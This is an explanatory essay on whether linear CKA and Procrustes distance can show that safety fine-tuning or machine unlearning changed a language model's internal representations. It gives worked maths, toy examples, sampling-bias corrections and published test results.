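# Can linear CKA and Procrustes distance show that safety fine-tuning or unlearning changed a model's internal representations?

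## Suppressed outputs, changed representations and the two measures

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) and Procrustes distance measure how similar two neural networks' internal representations are. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations at some layer, and treat each network's activations as a cloud of points, one per input. Each measure gives a single number for how well the shapes of the two clouds match. Researchers have used them to compare networks with different widths, depths and training sets. They could also be used for a harder task, checking whether training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, private data or a harmful habit from a language model changed its internal representations and not just its answers.

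A model's answers alone are weak evidence of whether its internal representations changed. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) started with a copy of the language model LLaMA2-7B that had learned a set of BBC news stories. According to one story, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. The team then applied negative preference optimization, a common unlearning method that penalises the model for assigning high probability to the text it should forget. Afterwards the model gave the year as 2004, but a small decoder that the team trained on the activations at layer 28, three layers before the last, still produced 2005.

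A wrong or missing answer can have several causes inside the model. One lies in the last step, where the model multiplies its final hidden vector by a matrix of output weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving the hidden vector along some direction raises every score equally, whatever that direction encodes has no effect on the text. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, for an idealised model of this step, that the output can reveal nothing about a fact while the hidden vector carries any amount of information about it.

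Deeper changes to the model can also stop it from answering correctly. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the word "unlearning", separates methods that lower the probability of chosen outputs from knowledge editing, which overwrites one association with another, and from refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know". Training can also damage the model so badly that it fails on every topic, including the targeted one, or it may actually remove the information. In all these cases, a tester who looks only at answers sees just that the model no longer gives the right one.

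### Unlearning and safety fine-tuning

In principle, unlearning has a fairly exact target, which *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines in the standard way. A developer trains a model on a body of data, then picks out a part of it, the forget set, whose influence should be removed. The rest is the retain set, on which performance should stay the same. The unlearned model should behave as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Unlearning therefore succeeds to the extent that the model matches the retrained reference, a model actually trained from scratch on the retain set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so most studies of these models use proxies, such as accuracy on the two sets.

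Even a model that perfectly matches its retrained reference can produce the unwanted content, because generative models generalise beyond what they saw in training. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard", the field's term for retraining, in quotation marks. Retraining without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman keeps those pictures from shaping the weights, but the new model can still draw something very like Spiderman.

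Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs. From here on, suppression means that the outputs no longer show the information or behaviour but someone can still read or restore it from inside the model. Removal means that nobody can read or restore it using stated tests within a stated budget. The definition includes a budget because enough fine-tuning on the right text would teach any model the information again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between the two, at which unlearning has weakened the information in the internal representations without fully eliminating it.

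Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs, usually by rewarding the responses that people or other AI systems prefer. Unlike unlearning, it typically has no forget set, and so no retrained reference model to imitate. It also does not always aim to remove knowledge. A model has to recognise a request about nerve agents in order to refuse it, so some trace of the topic must remain. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes this kind of alignment as a shallow change to the output that later fine-tuning easily erodes. It singles out deception as a failure in which the model's knowledge is intact and only its report is wrong.

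Researchers can use linear probes and decoders to test for information in a model's activations that its outputs don't show. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations, such as whether a statement is true or which of four answers is correct. The decoder that recovered "2005" is similar but more powerful, since it generates free text. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the question-and-answer pairs in the forget set and tested it on the remaining fifth, because a decoder tested on its own training pairs might simply have memorised the answers.

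A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and measures how fast the lost performance returns. In the same experiments, negative preference optimization lowered the model's score for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100. A little fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it back to 41.5. Some of that recovery may be re-teaching, because the fine-tuning text came from the same set used to score the model. Xu and colleagues address this by varying the source of the relearning data. They use no more data than the forget set holds, and they draw it from the forget set itself (the worst case), from related retained text, or from unrelated text. Recovery is slower with the last two, but when it happens it is better evidence of suppression, since unrelated text cannot contain the missing facts.

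### Three separate questions

Talk of whether unlearning "changed the model inside" tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Almost any further training shifts a model's activations somewhat, even training on harmless text, so a difference in geometry before and after training means little without a control. The control could be, for example, the same model after an equal amount of fine-tuning on neutral data, or two runs of the same procedure with different random seeds. "Representational change" here means a difference in geometry larger than suitable controls produce.

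Showing that the representations changed specifically for the targeted content depends on the choice of inputs, the prompts or images on which the two models are compared. If the activations move as much on retained material as on forgotten material, general damage or drift is the more likely explanation. To count as specific, the movement must be larger on the forget set than on the retain set, and also larger than in a control run on the same forget set, since some topics may be easier to disturb than others.

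Is the information gone? That is a question about what someone can still extract, and probes and relearning tests address it directly, if imperfectly.

A model's behaviour, the geometry of its representations and the information they contain can change in any combination. If the suppression happens entirely in the output weights, the hidden layers stay the same, so the model behaves differently with the same internal geometry. Refusal training could make a large and very specific change to the geometry by pushing harmful prompts into a tight cluster far from everything else, yet leave the details of each prompt fully recoverable within the cluster.

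### Defining the two measures

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit of the layer. Each entry is the activation of that unit on that input. The two models' matrices, X and Y, must use the same inputs in the same order, but the layers may differ in width.

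Subtracting one matrix from the other does not work for two separately trained networks, because the seventeenth unit of one has no reason to correspond to the seventeenth unit of the other. The problem is milder for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because their units match when fine-tuning begins. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance do not use this initial match. Their values stay the same when the whole cloud of points is rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled.

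Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Its linear form, used here, equals a coefficient that statisticians published in 1976. They adopted CKA because of a flaw in measures that treat two representations as the same whenever some invertible linear map turns one into the other. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank. Kornblith and colleagues then tested CKA on ten image networks of identical design, trained from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. The layer with the highest linear CKA was the true counterpart 99.3% of the time, while no variant of canonical correlation analysis, the main rival family of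 measures, did better than 15.1%.

Computing linear CKA goes as follows. First centre the columns: from each column, subtract its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the input set. Then form the table of inner products XXᵀ. Its entry for inputs i and j is large and positive when the two inputs push the activations away from the average in the same direction, and negative when they push in opposite directions. Do the same for Y. Both tables have one row and one column per input, whatever the widths of the layers, so they can be multiplied entry by entry and the products summed. The sum comes out equal to ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives

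CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the two tables are identical up to scale.

Procrustes distance starts with the same centring. Next, divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm so that both have norm 1. Then turn one cloud, reflecting it if that helps, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure what is left:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

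Here R ranges over the orthogonal matrices, those that rotate or reflect without stretching. If one layer is wider than the other, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Nobody has to search for R by trial and error. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R, and its largest possible value is the nuclear norm of XᵀY, written ‖XᵀY‖∗, which is the sum of that matrix's singular values. So

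d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗) = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

where the second form holds once both norms are 1. The distance runs from 0 for clouds of the same shape to √2, about 1.41.

Published numbers need to be compared with care because papers report different versions of these measures. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2, and subtracts CKA from 1 to turn it into a dissimilarity. It also transposes the matrices, so that units are rows. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reports 1 minus the unsquared Procrustes distance, so higher values mean greater similarity.

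A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take four prompts and a layer of two units, before and after some further training.

| Prompt | Before | Before, centred | After | After, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 6) | (0, 2) |
| B | (5, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 6) | (0, 2) |
| C | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, −2) |
| D | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, −2) |

Before training, the first unit separates A and B from C and D by a wide margin, and the second unit separates A and C from B and D by a narrower one. After training, the wide separation has moved to the second unit and the narrow one is gone, so A and B have identical activations, as do C and D.

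For linear CKA, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √272, or about 16.49. YᵀY and YᵀX each have a single nonzero entry, 16, so their norms are both 16. The score is 16² / (16.49 × 16), or about 0.97.

For Procrustes distance, the norms of the centred matrices are √20 and 4. The nuclear norm of XᵀY is 16, and dividing it by both norms gives 16 / (4.47 × 4), or 0.894. The distance is √(2 − 1.789), which is 0.46. The best R swaps the two units back. The squared convention would give 0.21, and a similarity in the style of Bo and colleagues would be 0.54.

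The layer used to encode two distinctions and now encodes only one, yet linear CKA between its old and new representations is still 0.97 out of 1. Procrustes distance shows the loss more clearly because it weights large and small directions of variation differently from CKA.

### The inference under test

The case for turning these measures on unlearned and safety-tuned models is an argument by extension from ordinary training:

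1. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance separate trained networks from untrained ones.
2. Safety fine-tuning and unlearning are also training. They mostly adjust the same weights by the same kind of small steps.
3. So the measures should reveal what safety fine-tuning and unlearning leave behind.

The evidence for the first premise comes from image networks, where Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA separates trained from untrained networks, and Bo and colleagues found that both measures do. The premise should be limited to image networks because *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that neither measure distinguished pretrained from untrained networks in one set of recurrent networks, which process their input step by step.

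On the weak reading, linear CKA and Procrustes distance show that something changed inside the model if their scores change more after unlearning or safety fine-tuning than after a control run. The strong reading treats the size of the change as a sign of what happened, so a representation still close to the original points to suppression and a distant one to removal. Xu and colleagues come close to this reading when they use CKA, alongside other tools, to help distinguish forgetting that relearning can reverse from forgetting that it cannot.

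## What the mathematics lets each measure detect

If we take the size of a score as a sign that information was suppressed or removed, we assume that the score tracks the information in a layer. We can test that assumption with algebra, without training a model. Because both measures are formulas, we can make a known change to a set of points, calculate how each score responds, and compare the result with what a probe would recover.

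### Scores as agreement between readouts

Harvey and colleagues connect both measures to linear decoding, which is what a linear probe does. Take a target z, a list with one number per input, such as +1 for each prompt about a forgotten topic and −1 for every other prompt. A linear readout multiplies each input's activations by a weight vector w and adds up the results, so the readout for the whole input set is Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximises

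(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) ‖w‖²

where n is the number of inputs and b is a positive constant. The first term rewards readouts that line up with the target, and the second charges for large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz / (bn), which makes the readout XXᵀz / (bn). XXᵀ is the table of inner products from the definition of linear CKA. Multiplying any target by this table therefore gives the layer's best readout of it, as long as large weights carry a cost.

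The same steps give a readout from the second model's layer, and the inner product of the two readouts measures the layers' agreement on z. Averaging this agreement over random targets with uncorrelated entries of equal variance gives, up to a constant, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. This sum is the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing the average agreement by the square root of the product of the two layers' average agreements with themselves, as in a correlation, gives linear CKA exactly.

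Most of the targets in this average amount to random labellings of the prompts and are of no interest. With 1,000 prompts there are 999 independent targets after centring, and "is this prompt about the forgotten topic?" is only one of them. The average can therefore barely change even when one target is lost completely. If a layer has 1,000 equally strong directions and training deletes one, linear CKA between the old and new layers is 0.9995 and the Procrustes distance is 0.03, but the accuracy of a probe for anything encoded only in that direction drops to chance.

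The penalty on large weights also affects which changes inside a model count as large. Reading a weak direction at full strength takes large weights, so the penalty shrinks its readout and the direction adds little to the average. Harvey and colleagues show that other penalties lead to other known measures. Penalizing the variance of the readout instead gives canonical correlation analysis, in which every direction counts equally. Penalizing both the weights and the variance gives a distance based on ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe.

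A researcher does not have to average over decoding targets. Harvey and colleagues also work out the target on which two layers agree least, but centring makes this a poor way to detect a removed fact. A target that gives every prompt the same number has a readout of zero in both layers, so the lowest agreement can never be above zero, whatever training did. Fixing one target in advance, such as the forgotten-topic label, avoids this problem. Harvey and colleagues suggest doing so to test specific hypotheses, though the researcher is then more or less running a probe.

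For Procrustes distance the link to decoding is a pair of bounds. Let d be the Procrustes distance between two centred, unit-norm clouds, and let A be the average squared difference between their best readouts over the same random targets. Then

d⁴ / r ≤ A ≤ (4d² − d⁴) / r

Here r is the participation ratio of the difference between the two tables, which measures how many directions that difference effectively spreads over. It is the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A matrix with ten equal eigenvalues has an r of 10, and one with a single dominant eigenvalue has an r of about 1. For the difference between two tables of this kind, r is never below 2.

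A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average difference in readouts. At d = 0.1, A is at most 0.02, on a scale that runs to 2. But when r is large, A can be small even though Procrustes distance is large. Suppose half of a layer's variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 100 weak directions. Training keeps the strong direction but replaces the weak ones, and so half of the layer's variance, with 100 unrelated directions. Procrustes distance is then 1.0, out of a maximum of 1.41, but A is only 0.005 and linear CKA has only fallen from 1 to 0.99.

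### Changes with a known effect

The table below shows how each measure responds to five simple changes to a layer, and what a new linear probe trained on the changed activations would detect.

| Change to the layer | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Effect on a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weakest of three directions | 0.99995 | 0.089 | Cannot read that direction |
| Shrink one of two equal directions tenfold | 0.71 | 0.67 | None |
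| Rotate all activations | 1 | 0 | None |
| Shift the harmful half of the prompts along an unused direction | 0.93 | 0.20 | Separates harmful from harmless perfectly |
| Move one of 1,000 points very far away | 0.01 | 1.39 | None on the other 999 |

Apart from the rotation, the first row shows the smallest change by linear CKA, though it would show the largest if the scores tracked lost information.

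**Deleting a weak direction.** The three directions have singular values of 10, 5 and 1. A singular value measures how far the cloud extends along a direction, and its square is proportional to the variance there. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write linear CKA as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each layer. Each pair counts in proportion to the squared overlap between its two directions and to the product of their eigenvalues in the inner-product tables. Those eigenvalues are the squared singular values: 100, 25 and 1. A direction that training leaves alone overlaps only with itself, so it enters with its eigenvalue squared, which is the fourth power of its singular value. The three weights are 10,000, 625 and 1, and deleting the last direction gives

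CKA = √(10,625 / 10,626) ≈ 0.99995

Procrustes distance weights the directions by plain variance. The deleted direction is 1 part in 126 instead of 1 part in 10,626, and

d = √(2 − 2√(125/126)) ≈ 0.089

That is easier to see, though still small. A probe can no longer detect a property that only the third direction encodes, because every prompt now has the same value there. Ding and colleagues found this blind spot when they deleted principal components from a real language model.

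Small changes of any kind barely lower linear CKA. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting language models, proves that if the centred table changes by a fraction ε of its own size, CKA falls by at most 2ε². A 5% change therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.005. In one of the paper's examples, a merge of Llama-2-7B with other models, the table changed by 5.6% and CKA was 0.9992. This insensitivity is useful for fingerprinting, where a lightly modified copy should still look like the original, but it is a weakness when the aim is to detect the modification.

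**Shrinking a direction.** Now take two equally strong directions and shrink one tenfold. With singular values of 1 and 1 before and 1 and 0.1 after, the scores are

CKA = 1.01 / (√2 × √1.0001) ≈ 0.71

d = √(2 − 2 × 1.1 / (√2 × √1.01)) ≈ 0.67

Both measures indicate a drastic change when one direction is shrunk tenfold, but a linear probe with no penalty on its weights performs as well as before, because it can multiply its weight on that direction by ten. Shrinking the direction suppresses the information but leaves it recoverable, while deleting the direction destroys it. Linear CKA barely distinguishes the two, at 0.714 for shrinking and 0.707 for deletion. Procrustes distance does a little better, at 0.67 for shrinking and 0.77 for deletion.

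The probe will lose some accuracy here if the activations carry noise that did not shrink with the signal, or if its training penalizes large weights. A later layer that keeps its old weights receives the signal at a tenth of its former strength, which may be enough to change the model's answers. Uneven stretching must be fairly strong to change the CKA score this much. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, proves that under mild stretching CKA changes at most in proportion to the amount of stretch.

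Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotation, so if fine-tuning only rotates a layer's representation, they show no change, even though the fine-tuned copy's units started out matched to the original's. If the later layers stayed the same, they would receive scrambled input and the model would probably break. A probe trained on the original model would also fail on the copy. A new probe trained on the copy would do exactly as well as the old one did on the original, even with a penalty on the L2 norm of its weights, because rotation preserves that norm. The rotation therefore removes no information, but it does affect the rest of the network, and both measures miss it. Subtracting one representation matrix from the other, without first rotating them into alignment, would detect the change.

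**Shifting the harmful prompts.** Safety fine-tuning might teach a model to mark harmful prompts by pushing their activations in some new direction. Suppose the layer has 100 directions with variance 1 each, none of them related to harmfulness, and that half of the prompts are harmful. Training then moves each harmful prompt a distance of 4 along a direction that the layer did not use before. After centring, harmful prompts sit at +2 on the new direction and harmless ones at −2, so its variance is 4. The scores on the mixed prompts are

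CKA = 100 / √(100 × 116) ≈ 0.93

d = √(2 − 2√(100/104)) ≈ 0.20

The 116 is the sum of 100 from the old directions and 4² from the new one, because CKA squares variances. Lengthening the shift to 20 lowers CKA to 0.10 and raises Procrustes distance to 0.77. The layer has lost nothing and now encodes something new, yet on the strong reading a CKA of 0.10 would be good evidence of removal.

The result depends on the input set. On the harmful prompts alone, every point has moved by the same vector. Both measures subtract the mean activation, which removes this shift, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0 however large the shift was. The harmless prompts alone also show no change. A researcher who scored the forget set and the retain set separately would therefore miss the effect. Scoring them together as well would detect it, as would comparing the average activation on each set before and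 after training.

Adding random noise can also lower CKA without removing any information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses a representation that gains strong noise in many irrelevant dimensions. If the original signal occupies k dimensions and there are n inputs, CKA between the clean and noisy versions can fall to roughly √(k/n) or lower. With 10 signal dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/n) is about 0.1.

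### One distant point

The last row of the table covers a representation of 1,000 inputs with 100 equally strong directions, in which a single input moves away from the rest along an unused direction. The scores depend on how far that input moves.

| Distance moved, relative to a typical point's distance from the centre | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.71 | 0.29 |
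| 100 times | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 times | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Suppose one of 1,000 points moves to 100 times the typical distance, while the other 999 do not move relative to one another. That outlier accounts for nearly all of the new inner-product table, and the old table has nothing that matches it. Both measures then make the two layers look almost unrelated, even though only one point has moved relative to the rest. As the outlier moves farther out, this happens sooner with linear CKA than with Procrustes distance because CKA squares variances.

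Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved the general result behind these numbers. Split a centred cloud into two groups and move one of them farther and farther away in any fixed direction. Linear CKA between the original cloud and the altered one approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / s) × √r

where ρ is the share of points that stay put, m is the mean of those points, s is the average squared length over the whole original cloud, and r is the participation ratio of the cloud's covariance. Only relative positions matter after centring, so moving one point away from 999 is the same as moving 999 away from one, and ρ is 1/1,000. For a point of typical length, ‖m‖² equals s. With 100 equal directions √r is 10, and the limit is 10/999, or about 0.01.

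The theorem also covers larger groups of points, which Davari and colleagues tested. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes that a flat boundary could separate, then moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement of points within each cube stayed the same and the gap between the cubes only grew, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. They then took a small image classifier's activations on 10,000 training images, from the last layer before the output, and moved one class's activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

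They also set CKA to values they chose. Starting from an image network with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training it with two goals: keep the outputs close to the original network's, and move the CKA between each pair of layers towards a target. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In one of the manipulated networks, they found that training had done this by moving the representations of a group of images from a single class far from everything else, although the training goals did not specify this method.

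*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves an extreme version of this conclusion by constructing pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but whose linear CKA tends to zero.

CKA can still be useful despite these limits. Davari and colleagues say that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications, and their strongest warning is about models whose training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. That warning fits unlearning fairly well, because if a regulator or customer treated low CKA as proof of deep unlearning, a developer could lower CKA without removing anything and with almost no loss in performance.

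Transformers also produce outliers naturally. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes individual activation values that are far larger than the rest and occur at very few tokens, usually the first. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured six language models on 7,500 school maths problems and found that the length of the first token's activation vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. They prove that a vector so much longer than the others must dominate the activation matrix, and they found that matrices in the middle layers have close to a single effective direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to one layer, after which the first token's vector is nearly the same whatever the text.

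How much harm this does depends on how a researcher turns prompts into rows of the matrix. Using only each prompt's last token leaves the first one out. Giving every token its own row includes the first tokens as outliers like those in the table. Averaging over all tokens mixes the first token's huge vector into every prompt's row. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) first used simple averaging and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs. It fixed this by dropping the first position before computing CKA and the Procrustes alignment.

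Centring subtracts whatever all prompts share, so it removes only part of the giant vector's contribution when prompts differ in length. The average over 10 tokens contains a tenth of the giant vector, and the average over 20 tokens contains a twentieth. If the giant vector is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one, those two shares differ by 50 times the length of an ordinary vector. The strongest direction in the centred data would then encode little more than prompt length, which unlearning does not change.

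An outlier that both models share is at least as bad as one that moves, because it hides real changes. If one of the 1,000 points in the earlier example sits at 100 times the typical distance, in the same place in both layers, and the two clouds are otherwise unrelated, linear CKA is 0.9999 and Procrustes distance is at most about 0.43. If unlearning leaves the first token's giant activation alone, a researcher who includes that token could see near-perfect similarity after almost any amount of change to the other tokens' activations.

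Models differ in how vulnerable their scores are to a few very large activations. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, saw very large first-token activations in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B, so how vulnerable a model appears probably depends on which tokens are counted. An easy safeguard is to check how much of the inner-product table comes from its few largest rows, and to recompute the scores without them.

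### Too few inputs

A forget set may hold only a few hundred examples, while a layer of a large language model often has several thousand units. With so many more units than examples, both measures make unrelated representations look alike.

Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The inner-product table of 100 such vectors therefore has large, almost equal entries on the diagonal, where each vector is paired with itself, and small entries everywhere else. A second, unrelated set of 100 random vectors produces almost the same table, so linear CKA between the two sets is close to 1. Procrustes distance is also small, because the points in each set are all about equally far apart. The two sets therefore have nearly the same shape, and a rotation can lay one almost exactly on the other.

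Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. For two layers with p units each and n inputs, it simplifies to

p / (p + n + 1)

Linear CKA between two sets of random noise with 4,096 units each is 0.98 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 40,000. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than noise does, which lowers this baseline, but the baseline still rises as the number of inputs falls.

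Because the floor depends on the number of prompts, it can mislead anyone testing whether a change is specific to the forget set. If the forget set has 400 prompts and the retain set has 4,000, the same formula gives floors of 0.91 and 0.51, respectively. The forget set could easily look less changed than the retain set just because it is smaller. Using the same number of prompts from each avoids most of the problem, although the floors would still differ if the activations on one set spread over more directions than on the other.

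Murphy and colleagues showed that the bias can mislead with real data. They compared the layers of two image networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled order in the fMRI data, and it was equal for both in the MEG data, which record magnetic fields outside the head.

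The usual correction goes to the source of the problem and leaves out the diagonal. Let K and L be the two uncentred tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. The corrected version of the product in CKA's numerator is

S(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the products. The other two terms handle centring, with divisors that allow for the missing diagonal. Debiased CKA is S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L)), and it ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it stayed near zero for random and shuffled data and kept a small positive score for correctly ordered fMRI recordings. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had already used the correction in a version of CKA that processes data in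 small batches, which saves memory.

Debiased CKA can still be biased. The corrected product S is right on average when the inputs are a random sample, but CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator can remove the bias entirely for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance when both the inputs and the units are random samples. The proof uses a family of cases that depend on a probability p, where the true CKA is p / √(2p² − 2p + 1) and the true squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√p. The average value of any estimator is a polynomial in p, but neither of those expressions is, so no estimator can be right on average for every p.

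The proof matters less for language models than for brain recordings, because anyone with the weights can read every unit and has to sample only the inputs. It matters more when researchers keep a random subset of units to save memory. Kang and colleagues show that this lowers CKA, while using too few inputs raises it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives the bias from both kinds of sampling, so researchers can correct for them together.

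Xiong and colleagues study an alternative that does have an unbiased estimator. It is the squared distance between the two centred tables, without division by their sizes. This distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, so a model whose activations all grew by 10% would count as changed. They also find that the variance of the error falls roughly with 1/n + 1/p, for n prompts and p units, so once one number is much larger than the other, increasing the larger one achieves little. For a layer with 4,096 units and a forget set of 200 prompts, the researcher needs more prompts about the forgotten topic rather than more units.

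Shuffling provides a check for either measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) randomly reorder the rows of one matrix many times, so that each input's activations in one model are paired with a different input's activations in the other, and recompute the score each time. Scores below a high percentile of the shuffled results count as zero, and those above it are rescaled so that 1 still means identical. This is especially useful for Procrustes distance, because the diagonal-free formula applies only to CKA. Shuffling can also confirm that a correction has worked. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA on shuffled pairs never exceeded 0.00054, with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units.

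Gröger and colleagues found that comparing many layers and reporting the best match also inflates similarity scores. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper models look more similar because they have more layers to compare. A search for the effects of unlearning has a similar problem, since the largest change across 32 layers will be larger than a typical one even if nothing specific happened in any of them. Gröger and colleagues' remedy also applies here, which is to run the same search on the control data and compare the largest value from each search.

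Shuffling, though, only gives the score to expect from unrelated representations, and those of a model and its fine-tuned copy are obviously related. Judging whether a debiased CKA of 0.98 reflects a change at all requires a control run, which gives the score to expect without such a change.

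## Tests of the measures on networks with known differences

Real training changes many things in a network at once, while each worked example above changes only one. Several research groups have therefore tested the measures on networks with known differences, usually ones they had trained themselves. These differences range from very large ones, such as random versus trained weights, to small ones, such as the random seed used in fine-tuning.

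### Trained and untrained image networks

The best evidence that the two measures separate trained from untrained networks comes from Bo and colleagues. In their September 2025 revision, they compared 19 image networks, including random-weight versions of four well-known designs, on 20 datasets. Most of the datasets contained altered pictures of everyday objects, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. For each dataset, they recorded activations, mainly from the layer just before the output, and computed the similarity of every pair of networks.

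They then scored each measure with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((variance of A + variance of B) / 2)

A contains the similarity scores for pairs of trained networks, and B contains the scores for pairs of one trained and one untrained network. A d′ of 0 means that the two sets have the same average score, and a d′ of 3 means that their averages are three standard deviations apart.

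Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity, had an average d′ of 3.73. The average was only 0.57 for canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and 0.55 for linear predictivity, which uses regression to predict one network's activations from another's. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 3.73 would mean that a random pair of trained networks scores as more similar than a random mixed pair 99.6% of the time. With a d′ of 0.57, this would happen about 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

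Bo and colleagues plot linear CKA's d′ on a chart but don't give the number. They name linear CKA, Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis (RSA) as the three measures that separated trained from untrained networks most strongly. RSA is an older method related to CKA that correlates two tables of pairwise dissimilarities.

They also checked whether networks with similar representations behave alike. For each dataset, they trained a new linear classifier on each network's activations and compared the classifiers' predictions and mistakes on held-out images. Behavioural similarity correlated with representational similarity at 0.70 when the latter was measured by Procrustes distance, 0.66 by linear CKA, 0.30 by linear predictivity and 0.22 by CCA.

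These correlations probably add less evidence than they appear to. The behavioural comparisons mostly separated trained from untrained networks. The weakest had a d′ of 1.68 on that task, while the best had a d′ of only 0.61 at telling convolutional networks from transformers. Any measure that places the untrained networks far from the rest will therefore correlate fairly well with the behavioural comparisons, even if it ranks pairs of trained networks poorly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested coarse distinctions, and they leave subtler ones, such as different initialisations, to future work.

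In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) set a harder task that included no untrained networks. They grouped 35 image networks, all trained on the same ImageNet images, into families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. Here d′ compares same-family pairs with different-family pairs. Linear CKA scored 3.91 and Procrustes alignment 2.96. Linear CKA also separated convolutional networks trained with labels from those trained without them, so it responds to how a network was trained as well as to whether it was trained.

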